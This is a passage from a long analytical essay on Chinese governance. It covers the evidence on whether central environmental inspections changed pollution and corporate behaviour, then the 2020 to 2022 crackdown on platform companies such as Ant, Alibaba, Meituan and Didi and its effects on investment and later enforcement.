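Feng and colleagues studied whole cities instead of power plants, using daily readings from 285 cities between January 2013 and April 2019. Their main method, regression discontinuity, looks for a sudden change in pollution on the date a team arrives, after allowing for the trend on either side. They found a drop of about 2.7 points in the air quality index, on which higher numbers mean dirtier air, or about 3 percent of the average of 79.5. The result is only weakly significant. If the inspections had done nothing, chance would still produce an estimate this large nearly one time in ten. Their graph then shows the index rising again over roughly three years, which they attribute to local governments slowly relaxing their supervision.

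Their case for a lasting effect comes from individual pollutants. Sulfur dioxide and PM10, a measure of airborne particles that includes most dust, rose in the first 30 days after the inspectors left but were lower from the second month to the twelfth. Fine particles followed no steady pattern, carbon monoxide barely changed, and nitrogen dioxide and ozone were mostly higher. Feng and colleagues think local governments concentrated on pollution that residents can see or smell, because residents complain about it and the central team follows up.

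An earlier paper makes that explanation harder to accept. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* (2019) used regression discontinuity on the same inspections and found that PM10, fine particles and carbon monoxide fell, but sulfur dioxide did not. It attributes this pattern to which pollutants the central government uses to assess local officials. Each explanation fits its own paper's results but fits the other's poorly. Feng and colleagues also found in their own checks that temperature, rain and wind all changed significantly when the inspectors arrived. They adjust for this, but an effect of 3 percent could easily depend on how well the adjustment works.

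Company accounts offer firmer evidence of lasting change, because buying new equipment is harder to undo than switching on a scrubber. Dong, Huang and Li (2025), in *Campaign-style enforcement and corporate environmental governance*, used the 2012 to 2019 annual reports of companies listed on China's stock exchanges. After an inspection, heavy polluters raised their spending on measures such as wastewater treatment and desulfurization, compared with other companies. Local governments achieved this mainly through punishments, not subsidies. Small firms responded more than large ones.

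Dong, Huang and Li find that the increase was smaller in cities where government and business were close. Feng and colleagues seem to find the opposite, reporting that inspections reduced pollution more in such cities. Both papers use a "closeness" score for Chinese cities, but Dong, Huang and Li treat it as a sign of collusion, while Feng and colleagues treat it as a sign that officials respond to companies' legitimate needs. The score may well reflect some of both.

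Shen and colleagues ask whether the inspections weakened the protection that important companies enjoyed. Before the inspections, firms with more economic influence broke more emission standards and received fewer penalties. Afterwards the gap narrowed significantly. In the 2023 version of the paper, they measured influence by a firm's share of its city's industrial output and counted violations using the smokestack monitors. Up to 2016, firms with a larger share had more violations, even compared with firms in the same province and industry with the same output. In 2017 and 2018 the link was close to zero.

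In the earlier period, the link was strongest in cities whose party secretary had been in office for two years or less. *Recentralization and the long-lasting effect of campaign-style enforcement*, by Dong, Ran and colleagues, reports something similar about the environment ministry's meetings with local leaders, like the one with the mayor of Linyi. From 2014 to 2016, the meetings worked better where local officials had served longer. A leader in the third or fourth year of a term may be closer to a promotion decision, and so have more to lose from a bad report.

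### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it measures | What it compares | How long it follows the effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karplus and Wu | Sulfur dioxide at coal plants | Inspected and not-yet-inspected cities | Weeks and months | Large fall, more than half of it temporary |
| Feng and colleagues | Air quality in whole cities | Days before and after a team's arrival | Twelve months for single pollutants | Small fall, lasting for two pollutants |
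| Dong, Huang and Li | Spending on pollution control | Heavy polluters and other companies | Years, up to 2019 | Higher spending |
| Shen and colleagues | Violations by influential firms | Firms with more and less influence | Years, up to 2018 | Narrower gap |

Much of the disagreement arises because these studies measure different things. A coal plant can turn off its scrubber after the inspectors leave while a nearby chemical company finishes building a treatment works. City air also contains pollution from traffic, heating and the neighbouring province, which dilutes the effect of changes at any single plant. This helps explain why Feng and colleagues' estimate is so much smaller.

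Shen and colleagues measure the gap between influential firms and others, not total pollution. The gap would close if influential firms behaved better or if everyone else behaved worse, so their finding does not contradict a rebound in sulfur dioxide. If every plant in a city reverted to the same extent, total pollution would rise while the gap stayed closed.

They also decided against difference-in-differences. Inspectors visited whole provinces at a time, so the method would have ruled out the comparisons between firms in the same province that the study was designed to make. Their data were also yearly, which would have combined the months before and after a mid-year inspection. These are good reasons, but without an uninspected group, they cannot fully separate the effects of the inspections from those of other changes, such as the stricter environmental law of 2015 or the anti-corruption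 campaign, which was making it riskier for officials to protect polluters.

Findings also depend on the length of the period studied. Feng and colleagues' figures for sulfur dioxide would support opposite conclusions after one month and after six. Yearly averages can hide a rebound that lasts only a few weeks. Over longer periods, stricter standards had more time to reduce pollution, and researchers can mistake their effect for that of the inspections.

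When the first round began, nobody knew whether the inspectors would return. The central government did not announce that it would repeat the inspections until December 2017, after the round was over. Much of the rebound at the coal plants therefore happened while managers could reasonably assume there would be no second inspection. Shen and colleagues found that the gap between firms was no longer statistically detectable in 2018, the first year in which managers had been told to expect another visit. This fits their theory of repeated campaigns, but one year of data is limited evidence.

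### What unpredictable shutdowns cost

A constant threat of enforcement has drawbacks for companies. One factory owner in southern China, who had invested in pollution control, told a researcher that during campaigns officials had closed his factory at first for ten days, then for one week a month, and then for two days out of every three. He lost orders, and without that income he struggled to keep the pollution equipment running. He was considering a move to South-East Asia, where he thought enforcement was more stable.

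In Jiangsu, a coastal province with a large chemical industry, officials stopped production every few months in the late 2010s to reduce ozone in summer and smog in winter, or to clear the sky for political events. They closed whole areas, including companies that obeyed the law. At the end of 2019, a group of large chemical companies in the European Chamber of Commerce in China condemned these "sudden stop policies". The companies had expected their higher standards to protect them. They added that obeying the orders itself causes emissions, because shutting a furnace abruptly can force a plant to burn off a huge amount of carbon monoxide.

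After a deadly explosion at a Jiangsu chemical plant in 2019, officials pushed factories into industrial parks to monitor them together. One major violation could then close the entire park. The managers of one park tried to attract new tenants by boasting that they had already shut 35 factories for pollution, since any tenant risked being closed for a neighbour's violation.

Many business owners say they can tolerate an occasional campaign, and some of the cleaner companies welcome stricter routine enforcement, but they object to facing both at once. Yearbook reports from 283 cities indicate that this combination became common. Local campaigns against polluters, not counting the central inspections, increased from 2015 and rose sharply between 2016 and 2017. Routine inspections and fines reached similar levels, often in the same cities. A company could spend heavily to satisfy the routine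 inspectors and still lose weeks of production to a campaign.

The inspections seem to have reduced investment. After a team arrived in a province, heavy polluters permanently cut the capital they had invested in subsidiaries there by about 8 percent. This is compatible with Dong, Huang and Li's finding that heavy polluters spent more on pollution control, since a company can buy filters for its existing plant and build the next one elsewhere. Some of the fall may be welcome, because a province with less heavy industry has cleaner air. But if companies move production to a province with weaker enforcement, part of the apparent improvement comes from moving pollution rather than reducing it.

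*Reflections on China's campaign-style environmental governance* reports that Chinese legal scholars assume campaigns will continue and look for particular subjects the government could exempt from them, so that ordinary rules apply more widely. These scholars have mostly not responded by demanding an end to campaigns.

### When compliance lasts

The first requirement for lasting compliance is continuous measurement, because a regulator that cannot see violations return has no reason to act. But the coal plants show that measurement is not enough, since their pollution came back even though the ministry had the readings.

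Repeated inspections give companies a reason to keep complying after the inspectors leave. Beijing promised a second round and carried it out from 2019 to 2022. However, the studies that follow companies between visits end before or soon after that round began, so they measure the effect of expecting another campaign more than the effect of repeated campaigns. Feng and colleagues recommend randomizing when and where inspections happen, which would make it harder for a company to clean up only for the visit. This advice does not suit shutdowns like those in Jiangsu, which also affected compliant companies.

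The evidence is stronger for the third condition, a permanent change in who has power over the company, than for repetition. An inspection visit gives a city bureau the backing of central authority for only a month. In 2016, the government began reforms that moved control of local environmental agencies to higher levels of government, so that the officials who depended on a factory's taxes would no longer control its inspectors. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources*, which combines national data with fieldwork in five provinces, examines the transfer of agencies from county to city control. It finds that the transfer can reduce air pollution, probably because local elites lost influence over enforcement rather than because the agencies gained resources, since administrative obstacles kept new resources from reaching them. This supports van der Kamp's view that the main problem is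 protection by local officials.

A related reform of environmental supervision raised the number of penalties by 49.8 percent across 192 cities and improved air quality, though it increased enforcement less in cities farther west. But moving an agency from a county to a city does little to help it regulate a power plant that also outranks the city. When the second round of central inspections began in 2019, teams also directly inspected two companies owned by the central government, China Minmetals and China National Chemical Corporation.

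## The platform company crackdown, 2020 to 2022: how it began and spread

Private internet companies have no rank in the Chinese bureaucracy, unlike the state-owned power plants that city bureaus struggled to regulate. Even so, regulators left internet companies largely alone until late 2020. Over the next two years, officials halted what would have been the world's largest share offering, imposed a record antitrust fine and had the country's leading ride-hailing app removed from app stores. The crackdown resembled a campaign in many ways, but some of its main penalties were formal fines under existing law.

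### A decade of light regulation

China's leaders were deliberately lenient with platform companies because growth had slowed after the 2008 financial crisis and they hoped online business would speed it up again. In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched a plan called "Internet Plus" to bring digital technology into older industries. The council's annual reports from 2018 to 2020 called for a "tolerant and cautious" approach to platforms.

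In *Agility Over Stability*, Zhang (2022) describes how companies learned to launch a service first and get approval later. Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, operated in a legal grey area until the central bank recognized such services in 2010, and Didi's ride-hailing business did the same until 2016. Companies also lobbied over the rules. The E-Commerce Law took five years to pass, and during that time reports from Alibaba and Tencent reached President Xi Jinping and Premier Li Keqiang. Legislators eventually dropped or weakened many of the stricter duties in the early drafts. Top leaders wanted the Cybersecurity Law quickly, and its drafters took one year and negotiated far less with companies.

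Officials hardly used competition law against platforms. From 2015 Alibaba pressed merchants not to sell through its rivals, a practice known as "choose one from two". Its competitor JD.com complained to the competition regulator, which didn't open an antitrust case. Officials relied on other laws with low maximum fines, which companies paid as a cost of doing business.

Alibaba and Tencent also made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the antitrust authority. Many internet companies used a structure called a variable interest entity, in which foreign investors receive a Chinese company's profits through contracts because the law restricts foreign ownership. No agency wanted to review deals involving this structure, since a review might seem to legalize it.

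Online lending showed the harm that delayed regulation could cause. Between 2011 and 2015, the number of peer-to-peer platforms, which match borrowers with individual lenders, grew from 50 to 2,595. The banking regulator did not issue a full set of rules until 2016. By then, one of the largest platforms, Ezubao, had turned out to be a Ponzi scheme that defrauded more than 900,000 users of almost 50 billion yuan (about $7.6 billion). Investors protested in 34 cities.

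### Ant's share offering

Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs Alipay, planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise about $34 billion. Almost 90 percent of its revenue came from financial services, but it presented itself as a technology company, which investors value more highly than a bank. Banks supplied about 98 percent of the money for the loans it arranged, so Ant lost little if borrowers defaulted. The central bank, which might have to rescue those banks, had been drafting stricter rules for companies like Ant since 2018.

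On 24 October Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant, told a financial conference in Shanghai that state banks had a "pawn shop" mentality. He called the Basel Accords, the international agreements on bank safety, a "club for the elderly". A newspaper affiliated with the central bank soon published three commentaries that rebutted him point by point. On 31 October a committee of financial regulators under Vice-Premier Liu He decided that similar financial activities should face similar rules, whatever kind of company carried them out.

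Two days later, regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to supply at least 30 percent of any loan they funded jointly with a bank. The same day, the central bank and the banking, securities and foreign exchange regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives, China Daily reported. Fortune (2020) wrote that officials had warned Ant to expect the same limits on capital and borrowing as banks.

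The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing on 3 November, 48 hours before trading was due to begin. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites one article of the rules for registering new shares and one of the exchange's own review rules. It treats the meeting with regulators and the changing rules as material events, after which Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing or disclosure. The decision is a few sentences long, names no violation and imposes no fine; Ant was not fined until 2023. When Ant and its underwriters then called off the offering and promised refunds, the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2021) described this as their own decision, which it respected and supported.

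### The crackdown spreads

The table lists the main actions that followed. The figures for Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan come from *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）*, the annual report of the State Anti-Monopoly Bureau (国家反垄断局), a second name that SAMR took in 2021. The Didi figure comes from a forum of China specialists that DigiChina (2023) published.

| Date | Agency | Target | Legal ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
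| 10 April 2021 | SAMR | Alibaba | Abuse of a dominant position | Fine of 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), 4% of its 2019 sales in China |
| 13 April 2021 | SAMR, CAC and the tax authority | 34 internet companies | Administrative guidance | One month to correct violations |
| 24 July 2021 | SAMR | Tencent | Unreported merger | Fine of 500,000 yuan (about $77,000) and an end to exclusive music rights |
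| 8 October 2021 | SAMR | Meituan | Abuse of a dominant position | Fine of 3.442 billion yuan (about $530 million), 3% of its 2020 sales in China |
| July 2022 | CAC | Didi | Data security violations | Fine of over $1 billion |

SAMR began by publishing draft guidelines in November 2020 on how the existing Anti-Monopoly Law applied to platforms. On 11 December the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, made it a priority to strengthen antitrust enforcement and prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital". The final guidelines, which the State Council's Anti-Monopoly Committee issued on 7 February 2021, repeat that phrase among their principles. But the committee had removed several provisions that would have made cases easier to win, including one that let officials skip defining the market in difficult cases. Zhang takes this as a sign that companies could still lobby successfully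 during the crackdown.

On 24 December 2020, SAMR announced in one sentence that it was investigating Alibaba over "choose one from two". It settled the case in less than four months, although large cases of this kind could take years. The law allowed a fine of 1 to 10 percent of a year's sales, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba antitrust investigation*. SAMR applied 4 percent to sales of 455.712 billion yuan. The fine of about 18.2 billion yuan was three times the previous record, the just over 6 billion yuan that the American chipmaker Qualcomm paid in 2015, as Caixin (2021) reported.

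SAMR also sent Alibaba a guidance document with 16 demands, which Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba* translates. The demands include neutral search rankings, better handling of complaints and protection of personal data. Alibaba had to submit a plan by 30 April and a compliance report every year for three years.

Three days after the fine, regulators called 34 internet companies to a meeting. Xinhua's *Chinese regulators urge platform enterprises to rectify problems* (2021) names SAMR, the CAC's party office and the State Taxation Administration as the organizers. The companies had to inspect themselves, submit plans and publish promises to obey the law. Those that still broke the rules after a month would face "severe punishment", according to Caixin's *Beijing to Big Tech* (2021). JD.com, which had complained about Alibaba six years earlier, promised to comply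 with the laws on consumer protection, advertising and prices as well as competition.

Later that month SAMR began investigating Meituan, a food delivery company. Meituan had charged restaurants different fees, or delayed putting them on its app, to make them sign exclusive contracts. SAMR fined Meituan and ordered it to refund 1.289 billion yuan (about $200 million) in deposits that restaurants had paid under those contracts.

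SAMR also reviewed years of past acquisitions. In 2021 it penalized platform companies for 98 unreported deals, though the law capped each fine at 500,000 yuan. Tencent received a small fine over its 2016 purchase of a rival music company, but this mattered much less than the accompanying order to end most of its exclusive contracts with record labels within 30 days. In the same month, SAMR blocked a merger of Huya and Douyu, the two largest platforms for streaming video games, because it would have strengthened Tencent's dominance.

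The action against Didi came from a different agency and had a different legal basis. The CAC had reportedly urged the company to complete a cybersecurity review before selling shares in New York, but Didi listed on 30 June 2021 anyway. Two days later the CAC announced its own review, and it soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Detailed rules requiring data-rich companies to pass a review before listing abroad came only afterwards. Zhang reads the public announcement as retaliation against Didi for ignoring the advice, meant to damage its reputation. The CAC fined the company about a year later, citing national security as a reason not to explain the decision in full. Didi's app returned to the stores in January 2023.

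### Zhang's explanation: too little, then too much

Zhang argues that the years of leniency and the sudden crackdown had the same cause. Her model has five elements, whose initials spell HAPPY: a hierarchical system, adaptable leaders, parochial regulators, pliant firms and a public that must "yelp" to be heard. They produce a crackdown in this way:

1. Top leaders have great power but little knowledge of particular industries, so they delegate most decisions to ministries. They also adapt their priorities. After 2008 they wanted growth and supported the platforms, while in recent years they have put more weight on social stability and nationalism.
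2. While leaders favour an industry, an official who acts against it puts a promotion at risk, and the anti-corruption campaign that began in 2012 has made officials more cautious still. Each agency also concentrates on its own field. As a result, leaders hear about problems late.
3. Companies obey orders but try to shape them. Some sell early stakes to investors from politically connected families, who then lose money if regulators act. They hire former officials and play agencies off against each other.
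4. Consumers, merchants and delivery workers have few ways to complain. Most claims are small, and censors limit public criticism. Leaders notice when complaints turn into a crisis, such as the protests over Ezubao or the public anger after drivers for a Didi carpooling service murdered passengers.
5. Leaders then demand action. Agencies that had held back now compete to show loyalty and to gain powers, and courts rarely restrain them, so they go too far.

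One example of the last step is the draft rules on payment companies that the central bank issued in January 2021. The draft listed breaking up a company as a possible remedy for monopoly. The Anti-Monopoly Law did not allow this remedy for abuse of dominance, and SAMR, not the central bank, was responsible for enforcing that law. Zhang writes that courts slow such swings in the United States. In June 2021 a federal judge threw out antitrust suits against Facebook despite strong public pressure on the company.

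The model fits the Alibaba case well. JD.com's complaint led to no antitrust case for five years, and then SAMR opened an investigation 13 days after the Politburo's statement. The model fits the Ant case less easily. The central bank had pressed for stricter rules for two years while leaders still favoured light regulation, and the crackdown began after a billionaire's speech rather than a public outcry. Zhang argues that the central bank had an unusually strong reason to act, since it would bear the cost of a financial collapse, and that the speech led regulators to take the matter to senior leaders. This is plausible, but it relies on press reports of what those leaders felt and what officials told them.

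It is also unclear how much the leaders lacked information. In 2019 the State Council published an agenda for the platform economy that included many of the later measures. Leaders may have known about the problems for some time and preferred growth until their priorities changed. In that case, the leaders' choice contributed more to the delay than regulators' silence did.

### The dynamic pyramid

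Zhang wrote the article before the crackdown had fully ended. Her book *High Wire* (2024) also covers the easing, and replaces the five elements with three: hierarchy, volatility and fragility. She calls this the dynamic pyramid model, after a circus act in which acrobats form a human pyramid on a tightrope.

Hierarchy refers to the same four groups as before, with leaders at the top, then regulators, companies and the public. Volatility is the full cycle of lax regulation, harsh enforcement and easing. Zhang said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that the crackdown lasted 18 months, until the government sent clear signals in early 2022 that it would relax. She argues that China's response to Covid went through the same stages, from early inaction to strict lockdowns and then a sudden end to restrictions.

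Fragility is the main addition. Zhang believes that most of the regulators' aims were sound but that their methods did unexpected damage, including a loss of confidence among investors and entrepreneurs. Leaders were slow to learn of this damage, as they had been with the platforms' abuses, and they reversed course abruptly once they did. In *High Wire*, a review of the book, Yan (2025) summarizes the result as a vicious cycle in which each intervention creates the conditions for the next.

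Accounts of the cycle differ. Yeo, in another review of *High Wire*, describes a loop in which leaders use the loss of market confidence to justify still more intervention, but in Zhang's interview the same loss led them to ease off. If fragility can push policy in either direction, the model is more useful for explaining why policy swings than for predicting when or in which direction it will swing.

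Yan wanted more from the roughly 1,000 court judgments that Zhang collected, which take up little of the book. She also finds Zhang "quite diplomatic" about Xi's part in the crackdown. Xi's part matters for the explanation because policy in a system where one leader decides most things may swing for reasons that have little to do with the flow of information.

### The debate over motives

Many Western commentators saw the crackdown as a political attack on private wealth, with Ma as its first target. The timing supports this view, since the exchange halted Ant's listing ten days after his speech. Zhang cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Xi personally stopped the offering. Another reported reason for the halt was that well-connected political families held stakes in Ant through a complex ownership structure. State bodies have also taken small "golden shares" in some internet companies,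 which can give them board seats and a say over content.

But this reading doesn't explain why the central bank was drafting rules for Ant two years before the speech, why the crackdown reached Tencent, Meituan and Didi, which Ma did not run, or why regulators looked at merchants' contracts and restaurants' deposits. Nor can a fear of powerful billionaires explain why Shanghai's market regulator fined Sherpa's, a small food delivery service for English speakers, for abusing its dominance. The fine was 1.17 million yuan (about $180,000), or 3 percent of its yearly sales, the same rate Meituan paid.

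Others see the crackdown as China's late version of a worldwide turn against large platforms. American authorities were suing Google and Facebook at the time, and the European Commission was preparing new rules for the largest platforms. Zhang accepts much of this, and argues that China is exceptional in how it regulates technology companies rather than in why. The comparison helps explain the subjects that Chinese regulators chose, such as exclusive contracts and control of data. It cannot explain why a ministry finished in four months what would take years in Brussels, or why so many agencies acted at once. It also explains little about why the government ordered the private tutoring industry to become non-profit in the same period.

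In the DigiChina forum, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University rejected the term "tech crackdown". He argued that "tech" was wrong because robotics, business software, semiconductors and biotechnology were hardly affected, and venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. He also objected to "crackdown" because it implied a temporary event, while the government had permanently changed its approach to platforms, which it still wanted to succeed. He preferred "rectification", in the broad sense of correcting a whole sector. He thought companies should not have been surprised, because the government had begun drafting new laws on personal information and data security in 2018.

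Creemers explains the choice of industries better than the political reading does, and he is right that much of the new law stayed in force. His argument is weaker on the crackdown's timing and intensity. A policy agenda from 2019 does not explain why regulators stopped Ant two days before it was due to trade, and he concedes that companies may not have foreseen the "sheer intensity" of what followed. The record total for venture capital is also limited evidence, because the national total can rise while investment in platforms falls. Permanent rules can also accompany a temporary surge in enforcement, as when the CAC issued rules on tipping after its livestream campaign.

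An analyst at the consultancy Trivium China doubted in the same forum that the crackdown was a single event. The analyst saw a set of separate reforms, which officials grouped under the phrase "disorderly expansion of capital" soon after the campaign began. Some had clear results, such as the capital requirements for online lenders. Others, including Didi's fine in the analyst's view, left companies unsure what the government wanted.

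These readings explain different aspects of the crackdown, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Regulators drew their targets from long-standing complaints, many of them common to other countries. The dispute with Ant best explains why enforcement began in the autumn of 2020. Zhang's account of officials competing to follow a signal from the top is the most convincing explanation of how quickly enforcement spread to other agencies and companies, because neither a worldwide trend nor a grudge against one man would have produced that speed.

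### Formal fines inside a campaign

The crackdown as a whole was campaign-style governance, but it was not a special campaign in the strict sense, because no single notice set out its targets, phases and end date. Companies could only guess when it would end, so they could not wait for a known date as a livestream host can. Only the meeting with the 34 companies set a fixed deadline, and companies could be punished after it passed.

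SAMR's own report shows that the priority came from above. It describes the year's work as carrying out decisions of the party's Central Committee and the State Council, and the Alibaba case as a way to "set rules" and warn others. Resources shifted too, and although SAMR's antitrust bureau had only about 40 officials, antitrust authorities handled 175 monopoly cases of all kinds in 2021, up 61.5 percent from the year before. The State Council's antitrust commission also gained four members that year: the party's propaganda department, the CAC, the police ministry and the Supreme People's Court. With the court on a body that coordinates enforcement, it is harder to expect judges to check the results.

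The procedure in the Alibaba case looks much more like routine enforcement. SAMR defined the market, calculated Alibaba's share of it, named the article the company had broken and published a written decision. According to Pekingnology, the decision records that Alibaba waived its rights to respond and to demand a hearing. The company had 60 days to appeal, but JURIST's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation’s largest antitrust penalty* (2021) reports that it accepted the fine the same weekend. Its executives said that neither the fine nor the end of exclusivity would materially affect its e-commerce business, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China’s antitrust penalty for Alibaba*.

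SAMR called Alibaba's market share fairly stable, but by its own figures the company's share of platform revenue fell from 86 percent in 2015 to 71 percent in 2019. Alibaba could have used this decline to argue that competition was growing, though 71 percent is still a very large share. It did not make that argument, probably because it had seen what happened to Ant and judged that winning would do it more harm than paying the fine. The procedure was formally available, but the campaign gave the company strong reasons not to use it.

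The guidance document went further than the penalty. Zhang notes that such guidance is not legally binding, and many of the 16 demands had little to do with "choose one from two". By attaching these demands to a lawful fine, SAMR obtained promises it could not have imposed as penalties under the Anti-Monopoly Law.

Didi received a formal fine, but through a weaker procedure. The company lost access to app stores within days, long before the CAC had announced any findings, and stayed out for about 18 months. Because the CAC withheld part of its reasoning, other companies could see that ignoring its advice was dangerous but not exactly which uses of data were illegal, whereas Alibaba's competitors could learn from the Alibaba decision which contracts to stop using.

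The fines on Alibaba and Meituan made up about 92 percent of the money that antitrust authorities collected in fines and confiscations in 2021. But investors reacted far more to the campaign than to the fines. Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13 percent on the trading day after SAMR's one-sentence announcement, and the company lost over $100 billion in value, more than 35 times the eventual fine. When SAMR announced the fine, the shares rose by about 7 percent. Zhang interprets the rise as relief, because a fine of 4 percent of sales was a known and limited cost, and until then nobody outside the government had known how far the authorities meant to go.

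## After the platform crackdown: effects on investment and later enforcement

Alibaba paid its record fine and continued to operate. The crackdown also affected founders and investors whom no regulator had investigated, because they had to guess which kinds of online business were still safe to build.

### Start-ups in the platforms' industries

*Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2025, in *Management Science*) examines whether antitrust enforcement against large companies in China made room for new ones, as it is supposed to. The study uses difference-in-differences to compare 41 industries in which six large platforms (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com, Meituan and Didi) were active with 127 in which they were not, before and after SAMR's platform guidelines of February 2021. In their summary, *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*,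 the researchers report that monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66 percent relative to the others, and the number of new firms by 17.37 percent.

An industry counted as exposed if one of the six platforms had its main business or a subsidiary there, or had backed a leading company in it. Exposed industries included ride-hailing, online music, fitness apps and warehousing. The estimate excludes investments by the six platforms themselves, which the guidelines restrained directly, so it reflects what other investors did.

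An earlier version of the study, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (2023), has a somewhat larger estimate for investments, 26.73 percent, and gives the averages behind it:

| Monthly average per industry | Year before the guidelines | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Investments, exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| Investments, other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 |
| New firms, exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 |
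| New firms, other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 |

Investment in the exposed industries fell only slightly, and the drop could be due to chance. Most of the estimated effect comes from an investment boom in other industries that did not occur in the exposed ones. The number of new firms fell in both groups, but more steeply in the exposed industries.

The design can rule out anything that affected all 168 industries equally, such as the pandemic or the usual burst of deals after Chinese New Year. The government's restrictions on private tutoring in July 2021 might have caused the result on their own, so the researchers removed six education-related industries and still found a decline. In 500 trials that each labelled 41 randomly chosen industries as exposed, the average effect was close to zero.

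The design cannot separate the guidelines' effect from that of the rest of the crackdown. In the year after February 2021, regulators also fined Alibaba and Meituan, met with 34 companies and had Didi's app removed. The guidelines were also not a complete surprise, because SAMR had published a draft in November 2020, the same month the Shanghai exchange halted Ant's listing.

The exposed industries did not clearly begin to fall behind until February 2021, although they should have done so before the new year if investors had reacted at once to the Ant decision. February was two months before Alibaba's fine, so the fines cannot have started the decline, but they may have prolonged it. Venture deals often take months to negotiate, however, so a deal abandoned in November might not affect the figures until February. The monthly figures are also noisy.

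Rong and colleagues attribute the decline to uncertainty and found no sign that investors had simply moved their money abroad. Early-stage funding fell most, and new firms were less likely to resemble the big platforms. Investors who fully understood the new rules may also have had reason to hold back. Many start-up investors hope to sell to a larger company, and SAMR was penalizing platforms for unreported acquisitions at the time, so a start-up in a business close to Tencent's had lost some of its most likely buyers.

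The number of start-ups is also an incomplete measure of competition. If merchants on Alibaba's sites became free to sell on Pinduoduo as well, competition increased without any new firms entering the market.

### A record year for venture capital

Chinese venture funding reached $130.6 billion in 2021, about 50% more than the $86.7 billion in 2020, according to figures from the research firm Preqin in Caixin's *China Venture Funding Hits Record $131 Billion Despite Crackdown* (2022). The study's own data contain the same boom, so these figures need not contradict its findings. Multiplying the study's averages by the number of industries and months gives roughly 7,500 investments in the year before the guidelines and 9,400 in the year after. All of that increase was in the 127 industries where the platforms were not active.

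The two sources also measure different things. Preqin totals the dollars invested, so a few very large deals can produce a record year even as small first rounds become scarce. The study counts the investors in each deal, whatever the amount. Its main sample leaves out 16 industries that the government was promoting under its manufacturing plan, "Made in China 2025". Some of the money leaving consumer apps might have gone to these industries, and adding them back made the estimated decline slightly smaller.

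Angela Zhang thinks this shift in investment was partly deliberate. In an interview in Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she said the crackdown let the state steer investment towards "hard tech", meaning fields such as semiconductors, while money for consumer technology dried up. She saw few positive outcomes, if any, and thought the crackdown had strengthened the incumbents.

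The estimate of 22.66 percent may overstate what the exposed industries lost, because some investment may have moved to the industries they are compared with. If each of the 41 exposed industries lost ten investments to the other 127, each of the others would gain about three, and the difference-in-differences estimate would be a loss of 13. The estimate also doesn't measure the loss to the Chinese economy as a whole. A government that wants fewer shopping apps and more chip designers might count such a shift as a success, but the industries with the strongest incumbents ended up with relatively fewer challengers, which is an odd result for an antitrust policy.

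### The missing trillion dollars

More than $1 trillion is a reasonable rough estimate of the market value Chinese technology companies lost after share prices peaked in early 2021, but a much weaker estimate of the loss regulators caused. Commentators often attribute the full amount to the crackdown. The interviewer's question in that interview also includes the figure, without a calculation.

Other factors also lowered the price of these shares. An American law of December 2020 put Chinese companies at risk of removal from New York exchanges if American inspectors could not examine their audits. Large Chinese property developers began to default in 2021, and Covid lockdowns closed Shanghai in the spring of 2022. American interest rates rose sharply that year, which hurt technology shares everywhere, and the Nasdaq index fell by about a third. Alibaba was also losing shoppers to Pinduoduo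 and Douyin. Nobody can reliably estimate how much of the trillion lost was due to each factor.

Price changes over a day or two are better evidence, because fewer other events can affect prices in so short a time. One example is the loss of over $100 billion in market value when SAMR announced its Alibaba investigation. Another is the rise of more than a fifth in Hong Kong's main index of technology shares on 16 March 2022. That day, a committee under Vice-Premier Liu He promised to finish correcting the large platforms soon, and by transparent and predictable means. The committee also promised support for the property market and for overseas listings, which may also have contributed to the rise.

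A lower share price isn't always a loss to society. Part of Alibaba's value came from merchants being unable to sell elsewhere. If an antitrust case ends that restriction, the share price should fall, and merchants and shoppers gain some of what shareholders lose.

### How the campaign ended

The Politburo signalled the end of the crackdown on 29 April 2022, when it called for officials to complete the "special rectification" of the platform economy and begin "normalized" supervision (*changtaihua jianguan*). In December, the party's annual economic conference went further and urged platforms to lead development, create jobs and compete abroad.

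The existing cases took longer to finish. The CAC fined Didi three months after the Politburo's statement. On 7 July 2023, the central bank and other financial regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.123 billion yuan (about $985 million), including confiscated gains. They cited violations in areas such as corporate governance, consumer protection, payments and money-laundering controls. They also required Ant to close a mutual-aid scheme for medical costs and compensate its users. Tencent's payment company received a penalty of about 3 billion yuan the same day. The regulators said most of the prominent problems in the platforms' financial businesses had been fixed.

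Ant's fine came 32 months after its listing was halted. In routine enforcement the penalty comes first, but Ant had already lost its share offering and reorganized its business, so the fine served mainly to close the matter. Alibaba's shares rose on the news, as they had when Alibaba itself was fined.

Enforcement continued at a lower level. SAMR's figures for 2021 to 2025, reported in 新华网's *“十五五”时期反垄断监管着力点明确* (2026), include 659 cases, of which 369 were against companies for monopoly agreements, abuse of dominance or unlawful mergers and 290 were against government bodies that restricted competition. If these use the same categories as SAMR's count of 175 cases for 2021, the average for 2022 to 2025 was about 121 a year, nearly a third below the 2021 peak but still far from the neglect of the 2010s. The totals cover every industry, so they are weak evidence about platforms in particular.

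### Whether the platforms changed their conduct

"Choose one from two" is the obvious test, because SAMR fined both Alibaba and Meituan for the practice and published its reasons, which any competitor could read.

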